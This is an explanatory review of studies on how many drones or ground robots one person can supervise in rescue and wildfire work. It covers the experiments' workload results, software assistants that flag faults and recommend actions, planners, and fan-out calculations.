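One person gave the orders, but many others took part. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field. Other team members changed batteries and maintained the hardware, and one had to walk through the launch area with a radio device to revive drones that the scenario had disabled. A team leader passed on instructions. The researcher running the study relayed radio messages so that the commander did not also have to handle a walkie-talkie. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, a problem also seen in larger crews during the tunnel-accident exercises.

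The reduction in staff is still large, because the system replaces pilots and camera specialists, whose numbers would otherwise grow with the fleet. It does not replace ground staff or spotters, and Aspen's five drones will need both too. For a small department, the total number of people it has to send may matter more than how many of them command the drones.

The commanders also knew the system unusually well. Both had helped to develop it, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for 3 to 8 hours a week. Adams and colleagues say that anyone in the role needs training, and the exercise was too costly and dangerous to hand the fleet to a newcomer. The results therefore show what experts can do with a tool they helped to make, and a duty officer who uses it for a few fires a year could do much worse.

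Finally, the robots only had to recognise printed square codes, which were placed on walls and boxes to represent civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. A camera either reads a code or misses it, and the system looks up what the code means. A person lying under trees is much harder to identify, and real recognition software raises false alarms that somebody has to check. Adams and colleagues accept that this could increase the commander's workload, but the exercise did not show by how much.

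### Sixteen search missions with and without direction

If robots need so little attention, they may not need a supervisor at all. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested this with real robots in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. Several of these researchers belonged to the team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that tied for the top score in DARPA's contest for underground search robots and came second on the tie-break.

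Four of their 16 missions were earlier runs in caves, which they analysed from the logs. The people in charge had steered robots by hand for only 3.6% of the time, which suggested that the robots might manage alone. The other 12 missions were a controlled comparison at a test site in Brisbane. Three or four robots, some on tracks and some on legs, had 30 minutes to find 16 objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. In half of these missions, a supervisor could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In the other half, the robots chose where to go and the supervisor only confirmed what they found, so even the "autonomous" missions depended on a person to weed out false alarms.

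Two supervisors each completed one mission of both kinds on three courses. The mission records give these scores out of 16:

| Course | Supervisor | Objects found with direction | Objects found without direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total (of 96) | | 90 | 79 |

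Robinson and colleagues report 81 for the undirected missions instead of 79. The difference matches two objects on course 2 that the supervisor confirmed just after time ran out. Either way, the directed teams did better, and they covered about 11% more ground.

Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions. On course 2, an obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the undirected robots never properly explored the area beyond it. They found seven objects, while the directed team found 14. Across the other five pairs, the directed teams found 76 objects and the undirected teams found 72. One would expect this pattern if a supervisor is mainly useful for handling rare situations that the software can't.

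The supervisors said they stepped in to save time, send robots to promising-looking areas, get them through tight spaces and keep them off dangerous ground. They mostly set priorities and let the robots drive themselves, and steered by hand for an average of only about two minutes per mission. One admitted to intervening more because of a bad mood. Another recalled an earlier cave run in which taking over from the software had made robots roll over and damaged them. After watching the undirected missions, both said they would interfere less in future.

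So far this fits Adams's case well. A few high-level decisions were enough, and with four robots or fewer they improved the result. But when supervisors directed robots, they rated the missions as more demanding and were slower to start looking at new detections, taking 1 minute 43 seconds on average, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they had no robots to direct.

One response was much slower than the average. On the first directed mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the supervisor did not look at the report until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and confirmed it nearly three minutes after that. This was partly due to the rules, which scored a survivor the same as a rope and did not make speed a priority. The supervisors also did the undirected mission second on each course, so by then they may have recognised the objects faster. In a real search, though,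 a rescue could be late even after a robot had found someone, because the supervisor was busy with the other robots.

In the interviews, one supervisor also said that the interface did not show him motor faults. "I don't really have a way of knowing", he said, and he had to wait until he got round to that robot and saw that it had not moved. He asked for an alert. There were three robots, and each supervisor had about 100 missions' experience. Safety observers with emergency stops walked behind every robot, and one supervisor said their presence took the worry off his mind. Like the commanders at Fort Campbell, these supervisors could watch several robots partly because other people were watching the robots too.

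### HECTOR: fewer decisions through better planning

Newer software is designed to cut the number of decisions further. With the OFFSET system, the team wrote the mission plan in advance, and one of the commanders complained that there was no real way to change it once the mission had begun. When new information came in, the commander had to order new plays by hand. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that accepts changes while the robots are working.

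The supervisor can make four kinds of request: start a mission, cancel one, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. A new mission can be typed, spoken or based on a template. The software translates it into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. For example, if s means "the barn has been searched" and r means "a radio has been dropped there", then

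◇(s ∧ ◇r)

means that at some point s holds, and that r holds then or later. The symbol ◇ stands for "eventually" and ∧ for "and". The advantage over plain English is that software can check exactly whether a plan satisfies the formula.

HECTOR turns each formula into a chart of stages, the last of which means that the mission is complete. It then builds up possible plans one task at a time and gives each a score:

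χ = max Tₖ + η₁ ΣCₖ + η₂ Σwₘdₘ.

A lower score is better. The first term is the time at which the slowest team finishes, and the second is the sum of the teams' costs. In the third, dₘ is the number of stages mission m has left and wₘ is its priority. The weights η₁ and η₂ set how much the second and third terms count. When a supervisor raises a mission's priority, plans that leave it unfinished get a worse score, so the software rearranges the work without the supervisor having to direct individual robots.

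Next, HECTOR forms the teams, with spare robots in case some break down or a task turns out larger than expected. If a task needs at least four camera drones and the safety margin is 1.5, the team gets four to six. In a search, the robots first divide up the area. When one finds a victim, the software assigns the rescue to the suitable robot that can add it with the least extra effort, so the supervisor doesn't have to decide which robot handles each rescue.

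In Wang and colleagues' example simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 smaller ones. Each task contained 15 smaller ones on average, so an operator who specifies whole tasks has far fewer instructions to give than one who assigns every smaller task. People operated the system in the tests, but all the robots were simulated. The tests can show that the planner handles a large fleet, but not how often real robots would run into problems that need a person. In the formula at the start, HECTOR reduces G, but p remains unknown.

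The planner also needs robots that can communicate. Wang and colleagues say delays and lost messages mainly slow the planner, but cooperation fails if part of the team is cut off for long. At Fort Campbell, the network needed several restarts in one afternoon.

HECTOR does not handle targets that are both moving and unknown, such as a lost child who keeps walking, because they could wander from an unsearched area into one the robots have already covered, and the software could not determine when the search was complete.

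HECTOR can also miss failures that the robots don't report. It replans when the robots have finished more than half of their current tasks, when the supervisor changes a mission, or when a team reports that it cannot carry out its plan. A search route flown with a frozen camera would count as finished, so the supervisor would have no reason to send another drone over the same ground.

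## The case for an artificial team member that shares the monitoring

During the response to Hurricane Ian, three pilots with one drone each failed to notice that the camera was pointing at the horizon. At Fort Campbell, a commander with dozens of drones spent some of the hardest minutes of the exercise trying to work out which of them still worked. Supporters of an artificial team member conclude from both cases that software should share the monitoring, because people are good at deciding what to do about a problem but poor at watching for one.

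Watching a drone that works properly is dull because almost every check shows that nothing has changed. Software can read the battery level, position and speed of every drone each second. It does not get tired on the third night of an eruption, and it checks the twentieth drone as often as the first. The supervisor may know things that the drones' data doesn't show, such as that the road on the map is the only way out of a campsite. With software sharing the monitoring, the supervisor would still make the decisions but would no longer be the only safeguard against unreported faults.

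The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested a similar division of labour in 2000. According to the summary in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, designers can automate much of the gathering and analysis of information, but should automate less of the decision-making and action when mistakes could be severe.

Robin Murphy, who argues for a crew around each robot, also worked on an early assistant of this kind. *Intelligent assistance for human supervisory control of multiple robots* (Murphy and Rogers, 1998) describes software to help an operator diagnose problems in distant ground robots and plan a recovery. Murphy and Rogers wanted it to use information from nearby robots as well as the one in trouble. A rescue service could give such an assistant to a crew as easily as to a lone supervisor.

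### Four jobs for the software

Suppose one of the four drones over the grass fire starts to drain its battery too fast. An alarm such as "drone 3, battery 30%" shows that a reading has crossed a limit, but the pilot still has to work out how much that matters.

Software can also direct the pilot's attention. If drone 1 has detected a possible hot spot, drone 4 has slowed down and drone 3 is losing power, the software lists drone 3 first because that drone may not get home.

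To recommend a play, the software must also work out a response. It might propose bringing drone 3 back and giving the rest of its stretch to drone 2, then wait for the pilot to approve. Software that acts alone would carry out the same play and tell the pilot afterwards.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale deals mostly with recommending and acting. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards. All these levels apply only after somebody or something has noticed a problem, and noticing may be the hardest part of supervising a robot team.

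An alarm system becomes a team member when it also proposes or takes action, and the supervisor can question or change what it proposes. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues adopt three principles from earlier NASA research: the person should be able to understand how the automation works, information should flow in both directions, and the person should be able to override the software.

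### NASA's wildfire simulation

The NASA team built an assistant on these principles and tested it with ten certified drone pilots, who averaged 115 hours of drone flying. Each pilot supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire and the progress of bulldozer lines, the strips of ground that bulldozers clear to stop a fire. The pilots flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without, and the researchers varied which came first.

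Something went wrong on every mission. In one scenario, a single drone drew far too much current from its battery, which left it much less flying time than planned. In the other, a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four drones.

The pilots always had a map, a timeline with battery information, weather data and three plays. "Return to Base" brings drones home, "Emergency Land" lands them at a chosen site, and "Reconfigure Asset" gives one drone's unfinished route to another. Without the assistant, the pilots had to spot problems in the readings and choose a play themselves.

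With the assistant, pilots also saw a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the mission would not be completed on time or would involve injuries, lost aircraft or an unacceptable workload. Scores below 50 were green, scores from 50 to 79 yellow and higher scores red. A small graph showed the score over the past four minutes. Each time the score changed, a chat message gave the new value, and the pilot could type "why" to get the reasons. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the library for the drones concerned. The pilot could then order it, change it or pick another.

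The assistant made a large difference to how many pilots acted:

| Event | Assistant | Pilots who ordered a play | Mean time to first play | Pilots included in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fault on one drone | No | 2 of 10 | 77.5 s | 2 |
| Battery fault on one drone | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43.0 s | 5 |
| Worsening weather | No | 5 of 10 | 66.8 s | 5 |
| Worsening weather | Yes | 10 of 10 | 33.5 s | 10 |

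Dulchinos and colleagues say that most of the unassisted pilots never noticed the battery fault. The full response took two plays, one to bring the drone home and one to reassign its route. All ten pilots ordered both plays when they had the assistant, but only one did without it. Nine pilots followed the assistant's recommendation in both scenarios, and the tenth acted before it arrived.

The study was exploratory, and the researchers give no statistical test of these counts. However, each pilot flew with and without the assistant, so a simple check is possible. Eight pilots acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, each of those eight would have been equally likely to fall on either side, and the chance of all eight falling on the same side is

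2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1%. For the weather, five pilots changed in the same direction, which gives 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06. The battery result is therefore hard to put down to luck even with ten pilots, while the weather result is less certain.

The response times are weaker evidence. The averages leave out pilots who did nothing, so the unassisted average of 77.5 seconds for the battery fault covers only the two of ten pilots who caught it. The assisted average for the same fault covers only five pilots, although the text reports that all ten ordered a play, and the paper does not explain the gap. The table of times also lists two unassisted pilots who ordered a second play, but the text reports only one.

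### Why the pilots' ratings barely changed

The assistant had almost no effect on how the pilots rated the missions. The weighted workload score averaged 20.9 with it and 22.4 without. The pilots' questionnaire scores for situation awareness averaged 27.3 out of 46 with the assistant and 27.4 without. Trust in the system averaged 4.6 out of 5 with it and 4.3 without. None of these differences was statistically significant.

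Eight of the ten unassisted pilots took no action on a failing battery, yet the group rated its awareness as highly as when everyone acted. These ratings are weak evidence that the assistant did little for the pilots, because people cannot lower their ratings for a fault they don't know they missed. Pausing the simulation to ask pilots about each drone's battery would probably have distinguished the two conditions better.

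After each pair of missions, the pilots also rated whether the control station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events. The average rating was 4.7 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.0 without it, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Some pilots may have realised by then what they had missed. One later wrote, "Reminder from HAT [human-autonomy teaming] made sure I didn't miss anything". Nine of the ten strongly agreed that the assistant was useful for watching wildfires.

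The researchers scripted the assistant's messages and risk scores to fit the events, so the software did not have to detect anything. They describe no false alarms or missed events. The experiment therefore shows how pilots respond to correct, timely warnings, but not whether software could produce them over a real fire.

It also compared the assistant with no warning at all. A plain buzzer for abnormal battery drain might have helped nearly as much as the risk score, the reasons and the recommended play. Skydio's pilots already get alerts from each aircraft, so the useful comparison for them is between an assistant and ordinary alarms.

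This assistant would also have missed the frozen camera over the grass fire, because a frozen camera changes neither the battery reading nor the weather. A program could compare each picture with the one before and raise an alarm if the drone has moved but the picture hasn't. That check is simple, but somebody has to anticipate the failure and write the check.

### Advice on top of ordinary alarms

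*Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) provides the comparison that NASA's study lacks. One person supervised ten ground robots as they searched for green objects, with or without an assistant. In both cases, a robot that got stuck or found something sent a visual signal and a recorded voice message. The assistant added advice on what to do next, such as freeing robot 4 or spreading the robots out.

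To choose the advice, the software estimates how long the team will take to find its next object:

T = α₀ − α₁ ln A + α₂F² − α₃F − α₄D − α₅M.

Here A is the number of working robots, F is the number of objects found so far, D is the average distance between robots and M is the distance between the closest two. The researchers fitted the α values to 150 hours of simulated searches in which no robot broke down. They also timed 30 students to learn how long each action typically takes. The software then recommends the action with the best expected effect on T, taking into account how long it will keep the supervisor busy.

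Because of the logarithm, each extra working robot helps less than the one before. A fourth working robot reduces T by 0.29α₁, while a tenth reduces it by only 0.11α₁. A stuck robot is therefore more urgent when most of the others are stuck too, but an ordinary alarm would sound the same in both cases.

In two simulations with 16 people each, the assistant's advice raised the average number of objects found, out of 40, from 31.2 to 37.7 in an office building and from 30.1 to 34.1 in a factory yard. Another 12 people supervised ten real robots on an office floor for 15 minutes. They found an average of 7 of the 20 objects without advice and 14.1 with it. Across all three settings, 40 of the 44 participants did better with the assistant, and they followed more than 95% of its advice.

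Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that advice helped most with real robots because people found them more stressful, and some participants said they had been afraid of damaging the robots. This is plausible, but the real-robot trial was also the smallest and shortest of the three.

Keeping the robots moving explains at most part of how advice doubled the score. Idle time fell from 3,244 seconds to 2,720. These figures must be totals for the whole team, since each trial lasted 900 seconds, so the robots stood idle for 36% of the available time without advice and 30% with it. The area they covered rose by about half, so better decisions about where to send them may have mattered more than quicker rescues of stuck robots.

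These results strongly support directing attention and recommending actions in addition to alarms. They are weaker evidence about silent failures, because the robots in this experiment signalled when they were in trouble.

### An assistant for six search drones

Three members of the same group later helped to adapt the idea to drones. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) objected to training an assistant on robots that never fail, because real robots do fail. They recorded people supervising simulated drones and made about 1,000 variations of those recordings, for instance by changing the order in which a person handled alerts. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict how a mission would turn out after each possible action. During a search, the assistant shows the supervisor up to three actions with the best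 predicted outcomes.

One feature of the software looks for drones that have stopped making progress without sending an alarm, and advises the supervisor to check them. The supervisor in the Brisbane robot trials had wanted something similar when he complained that he could not tell which robots had motor faults.

The participants supervised six drones in a simulated town for 20 minutes at a time, looking for 18 to 20 targets. They found 20% more targets with the assistant, and the drones scanned 26.2% more of the area. Workload hardly changed, at 57.5 with the assistant and 58.9 without.

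The evidence for the extra area is stronger than the evidence for the extra targets. Barr and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. The result for targets had a p-value of 0.04, but a two-sided test, which also allows for the assistant doing harm, would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for area had a p-value of 0.002 and would be significant with either test.

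It is also unclear how much of the gain came from monitoring. People changed the drones' search settings or the difficulty rating of an area 6.75 times per mission with the assistant and 2.25 times without it. Flying faster or at a better height can increase coverage even if no drone gets stuck. Participants said they liked the messages about stuck drones, but the researchers did not test those messages separately.

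An assistant can save a supervisor's attention only if the supervisor gives some to its messages. In an earlier trial of the display, these messages and the drones' alerts were in separate tabs, and people felt so pressed to answer the drones that they often missed important advice. The display now shows both kinds of message in one list, in different colours.

### Reasons for the advice

Several of the NASA pilots wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation without having to ask. Rosenfeld and colleagues have some evidence that seeing the reasons could matter. In a simulated warehouse, they compared an assistant that planned one step ahead with another that planned two. Computer science students packed more orders with the two-step assistant (an average of 25, compared with 23.8), but followed only 81% of its advice, compared with 92% of the one-step assistant's. The researchers think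 the students may not have understood why the longer plan made sense.

That may not hold for everyone. Students of other subjects followed over 98% of the advice even when it came from a version that planned three steps ahead. They may have trusted the advice more, or relied on it because they found their version of the task harder. A fire officer under pressure could behave like either group.

A large language model could offer fuller explanations than NASA's scripted chat. Barr and colleagues mention a 2024 project by Wu and others that uses one to let a person communicate with a drone team in ordinary language. A long answer is no help if it arrives after a drone's battery has run out, but Barr and colleagues say the project did not test whether comments arrived in time to be useful and included no studies with people.

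### When software plans the routes

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida developed RoboLeader, which takes over route planning and leaves people to watch the video. In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) tested it with 30 people who supervised four or eight simulated ground robots in a town. The participants had to find 20 targets, 10 armed insurgents and 10 bombs, in the video themselves.

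Six times per mission, an obstacle or a new intelligence report required a change to a robot's route. When a route crosses a blocked area, RoboLeader plans a tight detour and joins it to the old route on the other side, so the robot still covers most of its ground. If an urgent task comes up elsewhere, the program plans one path to the new area and another from there to the robot's original destination. The supervisor can accept or alter each proposal. People in the comparison group had to notice each event and draw the new route themselves.

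Missions took an average of 20.7 minutes with RoboLeader and 23.8 minutes without it, a reduction of 13%. But people did not find significantly more targets with RoboLeader. With four robots, they found an average of 15.4 targets with it and 15.0 without it. With eight robots, the averages were 12.5 and 12.3. Their workload ratings were slightly lower with RoboLeader, but this difference was not significant either.

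People with RoboLeader saved time on routes but enlarged the robots' video pictures less often, although supporters of an artificial team member might expect them to use that time to study the video. Chen and colleagues call this complacency, a form of over-reliance, but people who enlarged more pictures did not reliably find more targets. Shorter missions left less time for clicking, which may explain part of the drop.

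*Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments* reports more encouraging results from a later experiment, in which people managing three vehicles, including the one they were riding in, detected more targets when RoboLeader ran semi-automatically or fully automatically. Both experiments used simulated scenes, and in both RoboLeader helped with the routes. Neither tested software that also monitors the video.

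### Software that checks search images

In an aerial search, most of the monitoring is looking at images. The drones in Barr's simulation run an image detector, a program that draws a box around anything that might be a person and gives it a confidence score. The supervisor sets two thresholds for this score. If the score is above the higher one, the drone stops and waits for the supervisor to confirm or reject the find. If it falls between the two, the drone sends a temporary alert and takes a closer look, then either raises the alert to the higher level or drops it and carries on.

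Low thresholds catch more people who are partly hidden, but also produce more false alarms for the supervisor to check. To see which effect mattered more, Barr and colleagues used recordings of eight participants to simulate how each would have done with different thresholds. Five would have found the most targets with higher thresholds, and the other three with their thresholds unchanged.

This is probably because the supervisors didn't have time for all the alerts. A more sensitive detector could therefore make a lone supervisor less effective, but a service with a second person to check images could use lower thresholds. One person whose only job is to look at the images could serve several drones, as at Hurricane Ian.

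Raising the thresholds has a drawback that the average does not show. If a person under a tree scores below the lower threshold, the drone flies on without an alert and the map shows the area as searched. This is a silent failure, even though the camera, drone and software are all working as designed.

Detectors have also done worse in the field than in the laboratory. Barr and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Manzini and Murphy, two of the three researchers who reviewed the mistakes at Hurricane Ian. The study's models matched the best published results on standard test images, but in real wilderness searches they marked tree limbs and rocks as people and missed victims. Barr's group saw similar trouble even in its simulated town, so a person has to approve every find. Newer detectors may do better, but a rescue service would need to test them on its own terrain and cameras before using them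 to filter what people see.

### Robots that monitor one another

Robots can also share the monitoring among themselves. The simplest method is a heartbeat, a short signal that each robot sends at regular intervals to show it is still in contact. *Increasing Operational Resiliency of UAV Swarms* (2024), a study from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, uses heartbeats that also carry the drone's position, battery level, signal strength and current task. If a heartbeat fails to arrive, the system treats the drone as in trouble and can send another to its last known position.

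With a heartbeat every t seconds, the system may take up to 2t seconds to recognise a loss. If t is 5 and a drone flies at 10 metres a second, it could be 100 metres from its last reported position by then. A shorter interval reduces the area to search, but the extra messages can overload the radio network.

The rescue drone films the site but does not pick up the lost drone. A person uses the footage to judge whether the lost drone is the right way up and has room to take off, and the rescue drone then tries to restore contact. If the lost drone also has enough battery and a working connection, it can rejoin the team. If not, the system marks the spot on the map and gives the task to another drone.

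In indoor tests with real drones, two small DJI Tellos flew as the team and a third stood by to help. The researchers caused the failures deliberately. The rescue drone returned the failed drone to the team on 9 of 15 flights in an open room and 4 of 10 in a furnished office. In simulation, it succeeded in 4 of 10 tests in a copy of the office and 5 of 10 outdoors.

These success rates of 40% to 60% measure recoveries, not how often the system detects a loss. Some failures were sensible outcomes, for example when a person saw that the drone was stuck under a table and called off the attempt. In others, the rescue drone crashed, which happened twice in the open-room tests, so sending another robot to help can cause a second failure. The system also needed a person to judge the pictures, which gives the supervisor a new task just when a drone has been lost.

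A heartbeat signal is a good way to detect a drone that has stopped transmitting, but a drone with a frozen camera would keep sending normal heartbeats. Another drone could detect that fault only by photographing the same ground and finding that the pictures didn't match. On a fire line, this would mean flying some stretches twice and covering less new ground.

### Acting without approval

Supporters disagree about how much an artificial team member should do on its own. Rebensky and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Ruff and others in which people performed best when the software asked for consent before acting. Manual control did not lighten people's work, and full automation probably left them too unaware of what was happening.

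Asking for consent takes time, though. In NASA's simulation, pilots with the assistant took an average of 43 seconds to order the first play for the battery fault. A drone flying at 30 miles an hour covers more than 500 metres in that time. That delay may be acceptable if the battery has several minutes left, but not if the drone is heading towards a helicopter.

The harm a mistaken action could do also matters. An unnecessary "Return to Base" loses a few minutes of coverage, and the supervisor can send the drone out again, but an unnecessary "Emergency Land" near a fire may lose the aircraft. It would make sense to let software order "Return to Base" by itself, with a chance for the supervisor to cancel, and to require approval for "Emergency Land" unless a collision is imminent.

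Plays allow this kind of arrangement because designers can set the level of automation separately for each step. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest automating more steps as people come to trust the system. Their experiment cannot show when that trust would be justified, because they describe no bad recommendation that the pilots could have refused.

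## How a supervisor's load grows with the number of robots

The FAA typically allows one pilot to supervise about four drones, while a single commander at Fort Campbell directed about a hundred real and virtual robots but was overloaded at times. The usual estimate of a person's limit is fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working effectively. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot performs acceptably without human attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person must attend to a robot to restore its performance.

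Suppose each drone works alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. While the first drone works alone, the supervisor can help 180/30 = 6 others in turn, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. That makes seven drones. The general formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Supervising seven drones is the best case, and it requires the supervisor to be busy every second and every drone to need help exactly on schedule. In practice, the supervisor also has to notice the request, find the right drone and work out what it was doing. If the drone waits 30 seconds while the supervisor does this, and the wait counts as part of the interaction, each interaction takes 60 seconds and fan-out falls to 180/60 + 1 = 4.

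Drones also have to wait when several need help at once. If neglect times average 180 seconds and interaction times average 30 seconds, and both follow an exponential distribution (many short times and a few very long ones), queueing theory gives an average wait of about 48 seconds with seven drones and 16 seconds with four. A 48-second wait does little harm when a drone is hovering until the supervisor answers a query about a hot spot, but it could be too long when a drone is drifting towards a power line.

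Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli point out in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* that the formula is for identical robots that work independently, and that the effort of switching between robots also affects the limit. Fan-out is also a weak measure for rescue work because it only counts the help a supervisor gives. A drone with a frozen camera sends no request for help, so it would raise the average neglect time and make the supervisor's limit look higher.

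### Independent robots, cooperating robots and swarms

The earlier formula for a commander's decisions, D = G + pN, had one term for orders to groups and one for robots that need individual help. Robots that have to work together need a third term:

D = G + pN + qN(N − 1)/2.

Here q is the average number of decisions per hour needed to coordinate a pair of robots, and N(N − 1)/2 is the number of pairs.

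For independent robots q is zero, so each added robot adds the same load. For cooperating robots the load grows faster than the team. With invented values of p = 2 and q = 0.5, and leaving out the group orders, four robots require 11 decisions an hour and eight require 30. These figures assume that every pair of robots affects each other. In most teams only some pairs do, so the load grows less steeply.

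In a swarm, software coordinates the robots and handles most of their individual problems, so q and p are both close to zero and the load comes mainly from G. Ideally, the supervisor's load would not depend on the number of robots at all, which researchers call "scale invariance". At Fort Campbell, giving orders came close to this ideal, but finding out which drones still worked did not.

### The FAA-funded model of delivery and wildfire drones

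The FAA paid a group of universities called ASSURE to study how many drones one person can supervise. Julie Adams, who ran the Fort Campbell study, was one of the researchers. The team began with about 100 earlier publications, which covered groups of two to twenty vehicles. None was a field study of the kinds of missions operators envision, and they lacked the data needed to model workload for more than about 10 to 15 drones.

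ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) relies on a computer model of a supervisor. The team had also planned a simulation with people but dropped it to do more modelling.

In the first set of simulations, one supervisor watched up to 100 independent delivery drones. The number of drones and the number launched at the same time affected workload most, but most of the effects were small, partly because the researchers assumed that load rises logarithmically with the number of drones. The modelling program normally adds the same load for every drone, but they thought this was unrealistic and based their curve on how long people take to search a display. On such a curve, going from 50 drones to 100 adds no more load than going from 5 to 10. That may be right for glancing over a map of drones that are all behaving normally, but the model can't confirm it because the curve was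 assumed.

The supervisor's workload in the delivery simulations also depended on other staff. In the best case, the supervisor handed any drone in trouble to a colleague whose only job was to deal with unexpected events, and workload rose only slightly. Workload rose more when the supervisor had to deal personally with a lost radio link or a mid-air collision. Industry experts told the researchers to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, and said the drone would resolve most of them without help.

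The second set of simulations was much closer to firefighting. Up to 11 drones worked on a ridgeline ignition, in which some drones drop small burning spheres to deliberately burn off vegetation while others watch the fire. The supervisor had almost twice as many different tasks as in the delivery case, many of which involved talking to colleagues on the ground. Workload was very high, and often in the overload range, even with four drones. Nothing went wrong in these missions, so the overload came from routine work.

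The researchers suspected from their field experience that the wildfire model overestimated the supervisor's load, and a later study with people supports them. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulated wildfire and reports that pilots can successfully supervise four aircraft even in complex situations. However, this conclusion depends heavily on how success is defined. In NASA's four-drone simulation, most of the unassisted pilots did nothing about a failing battery.

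Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* describes research, presented to a NASA working group in 2025, which found that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. Aptima, a research firm that works for NASA, limits this finding to the operations studied. Its scientist Samantha Emerson told DroneLife (2026) that the safe limit on the number of drones also depends on the air traffic and the size of the area. Communication also overloaded the six-person crew in the tunnel-accident exercises.

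### Wing's pilots with up to 100 delivery drones

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested pilots from the drone delivery company Wing on the company's simulator. Each pilot did two one-hour trials over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth, with a target of 25 to 30 drones in flight in the first trial and 80 to 100 in the second. In both trials, one crewed aircraft came close to the drones, then two did, and near the end the weather turned bad enough that the pilot was expected to pause operations.

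The researchers estimated workload from body sensors, much as at Fort Campbell, but this time they could use an eye tracker. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two trials. The pilots' situation awareness was good to very good. Adams and colleagues conclude that these results debunk the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

That claim is too strong. The eye-tracking data for the larger fleet came from only six pilots, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The larger fleet also always came second, after the pilots had practised for an hour, which could have hidden some of the extra load. The questions about situation awareness covered which nearby aircraft looked most erratic and whether the pilot expected to change the system's status soon, but not the condition of any particular drone.

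Still, the main result is plausible for deliveries. The pilots spent most of their time looking at the display of crewed air traffic, and adding drones doesn't add crewed aircraft to it. When bad weather arrives, pausing 100 drones takes the same decision as pausing 30. A search is different because every drone sends pictures that may show a person, and someone or some software has to check them all.

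### FleetScape: 5, 10 and 15 inspection drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied drones that needed help far more often than Wing's. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, supervised a simulated inspection of five city buildings. They wore a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site with the drones moving above it. Each pilot did three seven-minute sessions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in an order that varied between pilots.

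The drones photographed the buildings on their own. The pilot relaunched them after charging, took over when one lost its GPS position, and redirected drones to cover the buildings better. Before the main test, the researchers timed these jobs with three other pilots. A relaunch took about 5 seconds, a GPS problem 38 seconds and a new route 51 seconds. In seven minutes, or 420 seconds, they expected an average of 0.4 GPS problems and 0.4 new routes per drone. A drone also needed a relaunch about every 526 seconds. The share of the pilot's time that one drone takes up is therefore

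0.4 × 38/420 + 0.4 × 51/420 + 5/526 ≈ 0.094.

If one drone takes 9.4% of a pilot's time, the pilot can handle 1/0.094, or about 10.6, drones. Xu and colleagues get the same figure by dividing the average time between interactions by the average length of an interaction. The earlier formula adds 1 to this ratio and theirs doesn't, but the two agree if Xu and colleagues measure the time between interactions from the start of one to the start of the next. They treat 10.6 as an upper bound because delays and poor pictures in real flights would lengthen the interactions.

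In the main test, the researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked about the mission and the drones. The table shows averages. The totals in the last row are the per-drone figures multiplied by the number of drones.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
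| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness. Their figures fit this conclusion for awareness of the mission, but not for awareness of the drones. Pilots' awareness of which drones had stopped, why, and which would stop next fell by about a quarter between 5 and 10 drones, and hardly changed with more than 10. This matters more to a rescue service than the mission score, because a supervisor who doesn't know that a drone has stopped can't send another to cover its area. The study had only six pilots and no significance tests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

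Output per drone may have fallen at 15 drones mainly because there were few points left to inspect, rather than because of the pilots. The 15 drones covered about 90% of the site's 532 inspection points.

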